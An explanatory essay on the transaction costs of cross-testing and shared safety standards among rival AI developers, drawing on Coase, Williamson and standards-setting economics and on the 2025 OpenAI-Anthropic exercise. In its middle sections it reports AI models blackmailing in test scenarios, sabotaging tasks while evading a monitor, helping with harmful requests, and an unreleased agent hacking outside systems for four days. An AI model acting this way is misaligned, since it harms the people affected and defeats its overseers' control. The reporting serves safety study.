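# Transaction costs of joint safety evaluation and shared standards among competing AI developers

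## What are transaction costs, and which ones arise when rival AI developers cooperate on safety?

Transaction costs are the costs of finding someone to deal with, agreeing on terms, and making sure both sides keep to them. They are separate from the cost of the work itself. A homeowner who hires a builder pays for bricks and labour, but the time spent comparing quotes, reading the contract and inspecting the roof is a transaction cost.

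Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face such costs with one another. They compete hard, but they have reasons to test each other's models for dangers and to follow common safety rules. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described negotiations between OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 over a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. The two companies and Google were also planning their own standards body, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The three had been in talks since July, when Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.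 Executives and lawyers can spend months on projects like these before anyone runs a test.

### Where the idea comes from

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that much production happens inside firms, under managers' direction, because using the market has costs. Buyers have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of those contracts with one, under which an employee follows directions within limits. Coase also saw that a long contract avoids repeated negotiation, but that the further ahead it reaches, the less the parties can specify. Two AI developers face the same trade-off when they can either negotiate over every new model or sign one framework agreement and leave the details of future tests open.

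Coase returned to the subject in 1960 with "The Problem of Social Cost", reprinted in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* (Coase 1988). The essay lists the steps of a market transaction: finding out whom to deal with, telling them that one wants to deal and on what terms, bargaining, drawing up the contract, and checking that the other side keeps to it. In the 1988 book, Coase credits Carl Dahlman (1979) with reducing the list to search and information costs, bargaining and decision costs, and policing and enforcement costs.

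The 1960 essay is better known for what others called the Coase theorem, which holds that if transaction costs were zero, the parties would bargain to the arrangement that yields the most wealth, whoever held the legal rights at the start. Medema (2020) ranks the theorem among the most influential and most controversial ideas in postwar economics. In *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) treated it as a stepping stone to what he insisted was the real subject, a world with positive transaction costs. In that world, an exchange does not happen if making it costs more than it would gain.

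Without transaction costs, rival developers would already have run every joint test worth more to them than the computing and staff it needs. Joint tests are still rare, so either the benefits are small or the transaction costs are high, but the rarity alone doesn't show which.

*Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) explains why some contracts cost much more than others. Nobody can anticipate everything, so every complex contract has gaps. Williamson grants that most people keep their word most of the time, but when something unforeseen happens and the stakes are high, one side may exploit a gap, which he calls opportunism. The risk is greater when one side knows things the other does not, when courts are expensive, and when the parties have come to depend on each other.

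Dependence comes from relationship-specific investment, meaning investment that loses value if it is used with another partner or for another purpose. Suppose a developer's engineers spend two months fitting their tests to a rival's systems, and the rival then demands a veto over publication. The work is worth little elsewhere, so the first developer may give in. If it expects this demand, it will insist on a longer contract at the outset or decline to start the work.

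Common ownership, Williamson's remedy for the worst cases, would hardly help here. It would let a boss settle what a contract could not, but merging two leading developers would raise competition problems and destroy the independence that makes a rival's test useful.

### What developers would produce together

A safety evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers give the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and score its output against criteria set beforehand. Some evaluations measure dangerous abilities, while others look for bad tendencies, such as deceiving users or complying with a forbidden request when it is cleverly worded.

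An evaluation score means little until someone decides what level should cause alarm and what should happen then. A shared standard is a written rule, threshold or test method that several developers agree to follow, and it settles these questions for all of them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that includes both an evaluation and a shared standard. Developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. The shared standard is the rule that when a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and the other developers receive notice as part of a coordinated pause.

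Felstead, a lawyer who works on AI policy, gives several reasons for developers to produce safety evaluations and standards jointly. One is that people who trained a model and wrote its tests are likely to share assumptions that an outsider would question. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's public models. Exchanging methods also spares each company from building what another already has. Common methods also make results comparable. If one developer lets its model try each task once and another allows ten tries, the difference between their scores may have nothing to do with the models.

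Careful developers also fear that less careful rivals will undercut them. A developer that spends six extra weeks on testing may lose customers to one that does not. Felstead quotes an earlier paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, who call this a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each believes that defecting is in its own interest. A standard that binds every developer would remove the incentive to defect.

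This purpose requires much more of an agreement than the others do, because a promise not to cut corners protects a developer only while its competitors keep it. Knowing about a blind spot that a rival has uncovered remains useful even if the rival behaves badly afterwards. The costs of checking and enforcement therefore matter more for shared standards than for a single round of tests.

### The costs, stage by stage

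The transaction costs of joint safety testing are roughly the costs that would disappear if one company owned both models. That company would still pay for computing time and for researchers to write tests, run them and read the output, which are ordinary costs of testing. But it would not need a confidentiality agreement, so the cost of that agreement is a transaction cost.

Choosing a partner is probably the stage with the lowest transaction costs. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, a theoretical paper about labs that pool computing power, data and research results, Kapelko (2026) observes that so few companies are in the race that finding one another is no obstacle. The harder task is identifying what each has that the other could use. In safety testing, this means learning which tests the other company lacks and which models are worth comparing, when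 that company has reasons not to disclose everything.

Agreeing on scope is harder, because nearly every choice can make one company look better. The parties must settle which versions of which models to test, for which dangers, with safeguards on or off, and with how many attempts. Then they must arrange access. The deal that Rai describes would give each company API access, meaning use of a model through its developer's programming interface without seeing its weights (the numbers that training produces) or other internals. Even this limited access requires accounts, usage limits and probably exemptions from filters that would otherwise block a tester's prompts. Drafting the deal is also difficult, according to Kapelko, because the lawyers must avoid revealing, before anyone has signed, the sensitive information that it is supposed to protect.

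Adapting tools is a borderline transaction cost. It can be counted as part of the testing because engineers do it, but much of it is needed only because the two companies built their systems separately. It is also a good example of Williamson's relationship-specific investment, since software built for one rival's interface may be of little use with another's.

The costs of reviewing results divide in a similar way. Someone has to read the transcripts whoever owns the models, but the partnership adds the cost of arguing with the other company over whether an alarming answer is a real failure or an artifact of an unfamiliar test setup. The companies also have to agree on who sees the draft report and for how long, whether one can publish if the other objects, and how much detail it can include before it helps attackers.

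Enforcement costs arise last, but the parties have to consider them from the start. In the arrangement Rai reports, neither company would keep the data it obtained during testing. That promise is easy to write but hard to check, because neither company can tell whether the other has deleted a file or hidden a copy. A direct deal has no third party to arbitrate, and Kapelko counts the mechanisms for verifying compliance among its main costs.

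Some of these costs should fall when two companies repeat the process, because they can reuse a contract and a software connection. They still have to agree on the scope of each new model's evaluation and resolve any disputes over the results.

### When will a developer join?

A developer will cooperate only if it expects to come out ahead. For firm *i* the joining condition is

*b* > *c* + *l* + *r*

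Here *b* is the firm's benefit from cooperating rather than testing alone, minus the cost of the computing and staff that testing needs anyway. The cost of negotiating and running the agreement is *c*. The expected loss from leaked secrets, *l*, is the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage it would do. Legal exposure, *r*, is the expected cost of lawsuits or investigations, including any under antitrust law. Each firm has its own values for all four, and the condition must hold for both firms.

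The figures in the table are invented. Firm A leads the market and has more to lose from a leak. If testers have full access, it estimates a 7% chance of a leak that would cost it $50 million, so its *l* is $3.5 million. Firm B is behind and would learn more from the exchange. The last two columns show a narrower deal that allows only API access.

| Invented figures, $ million | A, full access | B, full access | A, API only | B, API only |
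|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit (*b*) | 5.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Negotiating and running cost (*c*) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Expected loss from leaks (*l*) | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Legal exposure (*r*) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Net gain | −1.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

With full access the two firms together would gain $4.5 million, but the deal fails because A would lose $1 million by signing. B could solve this with a side payment. Any sum between $1 million and $5.5 million leaves both better off, provided that haggling over it does not use up the gain. It might, because only A knows what its secrets are worth, and A has good reason to exaggerate. Cash between a tester and the company under test would also look bad. B might do better to pay in kind by taking over $1.2 million of A's legal and engineering work, which would leave A $0.2 million ahead.

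A cheaper contract can also get both firms to sign, with no payment between them. If a ready-made template cut each firm's *c* from $2 million to $0.8 million, A would gain $0.2 million and B $6.7 million. The API-only deal lowers the risk of leaks but makes the tests less informative, so the joint gain falls to $4 million. Both firms still sign it, and they may well end up with a shallower test than the one with the largest joint gain.

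Side payments can make a deal acceptable to both firms only if it produces a joint gain. If legal exposure under the full-access deal rose from $0.5 million to $3 million for each firm, the two firms together would lose $0.5 million, and B could not compensate A without losing money itself.

Kapelko formalizes a similar calculation. Two labs with asset values *Vi* and *Vj* would together gain (*k* − 1)(*Vi* + *Vj*) from a deal, where *k*, a number above one, measures how well their resources combine. Arranging the deal directly costs *s*, and each lab receives half of what is left. Because the split is even, the two labs always agree on whether to go ahead, so a case like A's refusal cannot arise. Kapelko also assumes, without deriving it, that *s* exceeds some fraction of the joint gain. That assumption is too weak to make a direct deal unprofitable, which would require *s* to exceed the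 whole gain. The paper is more useful for its list of what makes deals between labs expensive than as evidence of the size of those costs.

The joining condition counts only the firms' costs and benefits. If a joint test uncovers a flaw that would have harmed millions of users, their benefit counts in *b* only to the extent that it reaches the developer through sales, reputation or avoided lawsuits. The users also can't easily organize to pay for the test themselves. Coase discussed the same problem with factory smoke, which affects so many people that private bargaining is costly. He thought government regulation was more likely to help in such cases, but warned that its costs can exceed its gains.

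### When a high cost is worth paying

Some of *c* is useful. Two companies that spend a month arguing over what counts as a failure may produce a better test than either would have written alone, because each has a motive to find faults in the other's scoring. Using a template to avoid the argument would save money but could leave those faults in place.

Slow negotiation can also expose an agreement that ought to fail. Coase quotes Adam Smith's warning that dealers always have an interest in narrowing the competition, but adds that they also gain from widening the market, which the detailed rules of commodity exchanges may do. Safety standards could likewise narrow competition or widen the market. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, has warned that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else,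 according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has said industry-led standards would complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them. Consulting companies like Cohere would make a standard slower and more expensive to write, but it might also reveal a requirement that only the largest developers can afford to meet.

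Cooperation between labs can harm outsiders even when the labs mean well. In Kapelko's model, labs that pool computing power and data deploy sooner and have less time for safety research, so expected damage to everyone rises unless the labs pay a fee that covers it. A joint safety test doesn't necessarily speed up deployment, but the model's result becomes relevant if testers also learn techniques that make their own models more capable.

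Williamson presumes that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative that yields a net gain after the cost of switching. To show that a large legal bill is wasteful, a critic therefore has to name a cheaper way of getting an equally good and trustworthy test. Williamson makes one exception, for cases where the obstacles to a better arrangement are unfair, as they would be if a dominant developer dragged out the talks to keep its rivals from agreeing on a standard.

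## What does it take for rival developers to test each other's models?

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Each published a report, which makes this the best-documented case among leading developers. The reports show fairly clearly where the effort went and what the testers had to give up, but they contain much less information about what the testing cost.

### The 2025 exercise

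Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in early summer 2025 that each would run its in-house safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in June and early July for tendencies such as flattering users, helping with crimes and trying to preserve themselves. Anthropic also measured how well the models could sabotage a task while another model watched for sabotage. OpenAI (2025) ran different tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, including whether they resisted attempts to trick them into giving forbidden answers and how often they made up facts. Both companies published their reports on 27 August.

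The exercise took roughly three months from agreement to publication, including about seven weeks after Anthropic's tests had ended. Before publishing, the companies showed each other their results to make it less likely that either had badly misunderstood the other's models. This took an unknown share of the seven weeks. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in the meantime, so the findings on its models were already a generation behind when they were published, which is a risk of any slow review.

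The testers used the same public API as paying customers. Each company also relaxed some of the safety filters outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. Bowman and colleagues thank three people at OpenAI for facilitating the exercise, along with Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tests AI models and also works with OpenAI. They don't say how Apollo helped.

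This was close to the least demanding form that cross-testing could take. Neither company shared its weights or an unreleased model, and any customer could already see most of what the testers saw, so the expected loss from leaked secrets in the joining condition was small.

### Tools built for another company's model

Anthropic saved further effort by running its existing tools with as few changes as possible. It had built those tools for Claude, and they did not always suit the other developer's models.

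Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because it did not work with the version of the API that Anthropic's tools best supported. Anthropic also dropped every test that depends on the private reasoning text a model writes before it answers, because it could not see that text for OpenAI's models. The testers therefore had to judge those models on visible behaviour alone, without the text that can show whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test.

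Tool use caused a subtler problem. Many of the tests ask a model to act, for example by sending an email or running a command, and software called a scaffold carries the model's commands to the simulated environment. OpenAI's API has its own mechanism for this, but in most of its tests Anthropic used a text-only scaffold that it had tuned for Claude, in which the model types its commands into the conversation between special tags. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with this format in about 6% of all transcripts, and in a somewhat larger share of those where they tried to use a tool. Most often, the model wrote that it was using a tool and then ended its turn without doing so. Bowman and colleagues write that their own set-up was "almost certainly" to blame.

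The tool errors were concentrated in the tests that rely most on tools, and they mostly affected one company's models, so running more tests would not average them out. A 6% error rate would matter little if the errors were random. If a model would misbehave in 10% of runs, and errors spoiled 6% of runs at random, the testers would still record 9.4% even if they counted every spoiled run as good behaviour. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the errors made their results on deception and self-preservation less clear, but made no substantial difference to the results on flattery and misuse, which mostly depend on what a model says.

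The sabotage test shows how much a poor fit between a model and the testing software can distort a comparison. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks, a model has to finish an ordinary job and also complete a harmful one without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded at the harmful job significantly more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic used OpenAI's own tool mechanism, but Anthropic's software still discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which could especially hurt o3 and o4-mini because they reason at every turn. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to how capable each model was with this imperfect software, so the results partly reflect Anthropic's engineering as well as the models' skill at sabotage.

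Anthropic had also written a set of fictional scenarios around Claude's known weaknesses, including one that gives a model the chance to blackmail someone. It had to modify them before it could test o3 and o4-mini. In the modified version, o3 blackmailed someone in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but these rates aren't comparable with those of the other models, which were tested on the original scenarios.

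OpenAI had similar problems testing Claude. It left out one group of tests because the two companies structure a developer's instructions to a model differently. Another group of tests replayed conversations in which human testers had tricked particular models. Claude did well on these, but OpenAI warned that a model that resists attacks designed for another model may still fall for attacks designed for it.

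OpenAI tested resistance to forbidden requests by disguising each of 60 questions in about 20 ways and using an automated grader to score the answers. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers then read a large selection of the supposed failures by hand and concluded that grader errors caused most of the gap. In one case, a landlord who disliked disabled tenants asked how to hide it while staying within anti-discrimination law. The grader passed a flat refusal from Sonnet 4 but failed Opus 4, which had redirected the landlord to lawful ways of screening tenants. Mistakes like this affected every model but were more common with Claude, so without the manual reading OpenAI would have published a misleading ranking of its competitor's models.

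Both companies told readers not to treat the results as precise comparisons, but the exercise can still show that a behaviour exists. For example, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with clearly harmful tasks, often after only a direct request, and a scaffolding error could not plausibly explain that. A shared standard that stops a company from releasing a model above some score would need much better measurement, and therefore much more work on common tools.

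### What the exercise cost and what it returned

OpenAI found the tests "overall straightforward to run", but Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that direct coordination with other developers "demands substantial logistical investment". They expect closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing and see more promise in publishing test materials for anyone to use.

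These statements are compatible because OpenAI was describing how the tests were run and Anthropic was describing the coordination. The coordination is roughly the transaction cost, as distinct from the cost of the work itself. OpenAI also wanted more shared scaffolding and standardisation to make future rounds easier, which suggests that the "straightforward" process could still be improved.

Neither company appears to have published staff hours or a budget, and there is little other evidence of the effort involved. Anthropic's report has eight authors and describes one automated auditing tool as the most labour-intensive part. The tool produced thousands of simulated conversations, which the researchers assessed through machine-written summaries and their own reading. A second tool investigated each of six models 50 times, at about half an hour per run. These runs would have taken about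 150 hours one after another, and far less in parallel.

All of this effort goes into the testing itself. There are no figures for the time spent agreeing on scope, arranging for the filters to be removed and discussing draft results. "Substantial" could mean a few weeks of one manager's time or most of a summer for several researchers.

The benefits were modest, at least for OpenAI. Its own tests had already shown that its reasoning models tended to be safer than its other models, and it valued Anthropic's results as outside confirmation. The weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on. More of what was new came from unusual tests, such as whether a model would leak evidence of wrongdoing to the press. Anthropic learned about limitations in its own models and used the exercise to improve its tools.

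If the benefit was mostly confirmation and the coordination was a burden, Anthropic's plan to keep such exercises rare makes sense. That experience is weaker evidence about later rounds, which could reuse the adapted tools. Testing unreleased models could also be far more useful, since the developer could still fix what the tester found before release.

### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access

On 1 August 2025, between the end of Anthropic's tests and the publication of the reports, news broke that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. The complaint concerned the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and not the joint exercise. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI engineers using the tool in connection with tests of the forthcoming GPT-5. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty called this "a direct violation of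 our terms of service". Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product, to train competing models without its express approval, or to reverse engineer the services.

OpenAI's Hannah Wong replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry, both to measure progress and to improve safety. She called Anthropic's decision to block OpenAI from Claude disappointing but said that OpenAI respected it, and pointed out that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

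Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse took this as a promise to OpenAI, but The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not made clear whether OpenAI would still qualify.

The dispute is hard to settle from outside because a safety test and a product comparison can use the same questions. OpenAI had reportedly compared Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing, but also on how they handled self-harm and child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's terms depend on how the customer intends to use the answers, which a supplier can't tell from a log of queries. The supplier can trust the customer, pay someone to investigate, or end the access.

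Anthropic had already shown that it would end access for competitive reasons. In June 2025, the same month it was testing OpenAI's models, it cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy Windsurf, a coding tool. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan cited limited computing power but also said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* describes the joint tests as intriguing partly because they appeared in the same month as the cut-off. The reports still came out, but the cut-off showed that a company testing a rival's model relies on access that the rival can withdraw, perhaps over something a different department did. A careful tester would therefore want a contract that specifies which staff may use the access, for what purposes, and how much notice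 the rival must give before ending it.

OpenAI has since faced the same problem as a supplier. In August 2026 it told SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, that it would stop providing models to SpaceX's coding tool, Grok Build, on 12 November because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. OpenAI extended the deadline, and in early December the two companies announced a new agreement with stronger protections on the use of the models and their output, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. So two companies whose leaders have feuded for years were able to agree on rules for using a rival's model in three to four months. Unlike developers arranging a safety test, though, they stood to lose customers and revenue without a deal.

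### The agreement that lawyers drafted in 2026

In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic worked with their lawyers to put cross-testing under the binding agreement that Rai reported. Its terms included API access to each other's commercial models and a ban on keeping the data. It excluded unreleased models, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

The access was thus much the same as in 2025, and the main additions were legal. The ban on keeping data addresses the fear that a company will use the answers of a rival's model to train its own. But it would also make the testing worse, because a tester that deletes its transcripts can't recheck a surprising result six months later or compare it with the next model's behaviour. If the two companies then disagreed about what had happened, the company under test might have the only remaining logs.

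The draft agreement's exclusion of unreleased models is a larger gap. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI agent spent four days hacking into the systems of OpenAI and other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Tests under the agreement would not have covered that agent, even if both companies had signed months earlier.

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic signed an agreement to test each other's models, and news outlets have given incompatible answers. All of them rely on one article of 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, whose headline describes the near-agreement in the past tense. The Korean broadcaster SBS, which gave the fullest retelling, reported that lawyers had been working to finalise the deal and that a person who knew of the talks could not say whether the companies had concluded it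 before the July hack. Both companies declined to comment.

Other outlets turned this into news of ongoing negotiations, including Mint, in *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, and Rai, who added that details might change as the talks continued. Ehsan (2026) relied on a podcast's summary of the coverage and instead reported, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

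SBS's version deserves the most weight because it includes what the source did not know as well as what the source knew. In that version, the companies came close to a deal early in the year, and the outcome is unknown. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have announced a signed agreement or published tests conducted under one. The deal may well have lapsed, but nobody with direct knowledge has said so publicly.

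OpenAI and Anthropic were still talking about safety in September, when OpenAI's Chris Lehane spoke of their joint work with Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane was describing wider cooperation and did not mention this contract.

If the deal did fail, legal risk is a plausible reason. Ehsan points out that if a rival documents a danger and the company releases the model anyway, there is a written record that the company knew. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that the liability in such a case "would be enormous". On this argument, a company faces less legal risk if it doesn't know what its rival would find.

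That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI has since invited written criticism from other organizations. Later in 2026 it signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, they may see source code, training data and saved versions of models that are still in training. Their findings could leave just as damaging a written record. OpenAI was under political pressure by then, which may have made refusing look worse than the risk of liability. It is also easier to show source code to an evaluator that doesn't sell a competing model.

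Musk's proposal goes much further than the draft. In July 2026 he proposed that leading developers review each other's models before release, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. By mid-September the proposal covered xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies, though Musk admitted that xAI's rivals had not accepted it, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. If every pair of companies needed its own contract, eight companies would need 28 contracts and nine would need 36. OpenAI and Anthropic have yet to show that they could finish one contract, although they had already worked together once and were discussing only models that anyone can buy.

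### When the testers are not competitors

Government institutes, which have no products of their own to protect, have tested models together. Their experience helps distinguish the transaction costs caused by rivalry from those any two testers would face.

In late 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the work (NIST is the US standards agency that housed the American institute). OpenAI gave both institutes temporary access, and they shared their findings with the company before it released the model. Each institute ran its own tests, but they covered the same three areas of hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and both compared o1 with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

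| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level tasks from a set of 47 hacking challenges | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

In the American hacking tests, o1 beat every comparison model, but in the British tests it lost to at least one. Both results can be right, because the institutes used different challenges, and 32 of the British ones were private. The samples were also small. o1's ten-percentage-point lead in the American tests amounts to four challenges out of 40, and NIST warns that smaller differences may fall within the margin of error. The tests therefore give no single answer to whether o1 was better at hacking than its predecessors. The institutes avoided the work of agreeing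 on a common test, which left readers to reconcile the results. Readers can't compare the biology results at all, because the British institute chose not to publish its findings.

The institutes also had trouble with tools, as Anthropic would six months later. The version of o1 they received often made errors when calling tools and formatting its output. They rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from its errors, but NIST cautions that a version better tuned for tool use might have scored higher. This problem seems to arise whenever testers connect an unfamiliar model to software they wrote for something else, and commercial rivalry can't explain it. The institutes spent some of their limited testing time on these fixes, while Anthropic mostly left its tools alone and accepted less reliable results.

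The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which a group of governments launched in November 2024, chose an easier subject for its first joint exercise, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. American, British and Singaporean experts led the exercise. Anyone can download the model's weights, so the institutes did not have to negotiate for access or ask a company to relax its filters. In 2025 the network moved on to AI agents working in several languages. The participants had no products to protect, but they still had to work out a common method for running such tests, and they concentrated on that more than on how well the models did.

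## What do consultation-heavy institutions show about the time agreement takes?

AI developers and government institutes have run only a handful of joint tests, and their reports contain little about how long the parties took to agree. Standards bodies and regulators have much longer records. Many of them consult all interested parties before deciding, and economists and lawyers have studied how this affects the time decisions take.

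### The price of each extra consent

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can act. They weighed two costs that each member can expect. External costs are a member's losses from decisions others make. These costs fall as more members are required to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity because any member can then veto a harmful decision. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with each additional member who must agree.

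The cost of bargaining rises slowly at first as the number of companies that must agree increases. If any six companies out of ten are enough and one demands too much for its vote, the others can seek another company's vote instead. Under unanimity, no company can be replaced, so each can hold out for most of the gain. Buchanan and Tullock thought that the cost of bargaining in a large group might then approach infinity, if it includes the bargains that never happen.

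The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost. The table uses invented figures to show what one of ten companies might expect.

| Companies that must agree | External cost, $ thousand | Decision-making cost, $ thousand | Total, $ thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 2 | 82 |
| 4 | 50 | 6 | 56 |
| 6 | 28 | 14 | 42 |
| 8 | 12 | 35 | 47 |
| 9 | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| 10 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

Requiring six consents gives the lowest total cost. Raising the requirement from eight to ten would save the company $12,000 in harmful decisions but cost it another $115,000 in bargaining. If having no shared standard cost the company $60,000, it would accept a rule of four, six or eight consents, but it would rather have no standard than negotiate under unanimity.

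If the group's decisions can do more damage, so that external costs are three times as high, the best rule changes to one that requires eight consents, and the total cost comes to $71,000. The company would then prefer having no standard to having one under any of these rules. Buchanan and Tullock used this reasoning to explain why people demand something close to unanimity when a decision could take away their property rights. A developer might feel the same about a standard that could stop it from releasing a model.

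Their argument assumes that members choose the voting rule before they know who will lose under it, and that the losers have to obey. Members of a voluntary standards body can ignore a standard they voted against. This lowers the external cost but limits what a majority can achieve. If eight developers adopt a costly safety rule and two refuse, those two may be the rivals the eight were worried about. A standard meant to stop developers from undercutting each other therefore needs nearly all of them to consent, whatever the voting rule.

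Most standards bodies do not require unanimity. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) describes several versions of the consensus rule. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) requires that no important interest maintain its opposition on a substantive issue, and that the committee try to reconcile conflicting arguments. Two-thirds of the participating members can approve a draft international standard if the committee has made every attempt to resolve the negative votes. OASIS, a consortium that writes software standards, also requires two-thirds approval but lets more than a quarter of its members block a proposal. Under these rules, no single member has a veto, but overriding a determined minority is still difficult.

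### Committees and market races

Companies that can't agree can each adopt their own design and hope the others follow. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compared this approach with using a committee to set compatibility standards, which let different companies' products work together.

Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, model the conflict as a game between two companies. Each prefers its own design, but both would rather share a design than sell incompatible products. Suppose a common design is worth $10 million to each company, the company whose design wins gains another $4 million, and incompatible products leave each with $3 million. Both companies do far better with either design than with no agreement, but each still has $4 million to gain from getting its own design chosen.

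In the market race, each company can commit irrevocably to a design without talking to the other. If one moves first, the other follows and their products are compatible. If both move at once, they are stuck with different designs. If each company has a 40% chance of committing in any given month, the race has a one-in-four chance of ending in incompatible designs. In the committee, the companies talk before they commit, and each holds out until the other gives in. This makes incompatible products less likely but takes longer.

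Farrell and Saloner found that the committee was slower but did better overall, even allowing for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which the companies keep talking but either can break the deadlock by going ahead alone, did better still. AI developers already have something like it. While they discuss a common body, any of them can publish a test and hope that rivals adopt it, which is the approach Anthropic favours.

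The result depends on both companies knowing what every outcome is worth to each of them. Farrell and Simcoe point out that in the symmetric version, where neither design is better, tossing a coin on the first day would be better than using the committee because it would produce the same agreement without the wait. A long argument is worthwhile only if it achieves something a coin toss can't, such as selecting the better proposal.

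### When holding out reveals quality

Farrell and Simcoe built their 2009 model around that possibility. Two sponsors each have a proposal and know the quality of their own but not the other's. Neither gains anything until one of them concedes. This is a war of attrition, in which delay hurts both sides and the first to concede loses. A sponsor with a strong proposal has more to gain from winning, so it waits longer. The sponsor of the weaker proposal therefore concedes first, and the better proposal becomes the standard.

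The length of the wait depends on vested interest, which Farrell and Simcoe define as *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*. Here *W* and *L* are the shares of the standard's value that go to the winner and the loser. If the winner gets twice as much as the loser, *v* is 1. A sponsor whose proposal has quality *q* holds out until time

*t*(*q*) = (*v*/*r*) × ln(*μ*/*K*(*q*))

where *r* is the rate at which the sponsors discount the future, *μ* is the average quality of proposals, and *K*(*q*) is the part of that average that comes from proposals better than *q*. As *q* rises, *K*(*q*) shrinks and the wait gets longer.

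The table applies the formula to invented cases in which any quality between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the discount rate is 10% a year. The wait ends when the sponsor of the weaker proposal concedes.

| Quality of the weaker proposal | Winner gets 25% more than loser | Winner gets twice as much as loser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 years; 7% of value lost | 2.9 years; 25% of value lost |
| 0.8 | 2.6 years; 23% of value lost | 10.2 years; 64% of value lost |

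The delay is longest when both proposals are good, which is when the choice between them matters least. Impatience shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the share of the value that the companies lose. At a discount rate of 50% a year, every delay in the table would be a fifth as long, but each month would lose them five times as much.

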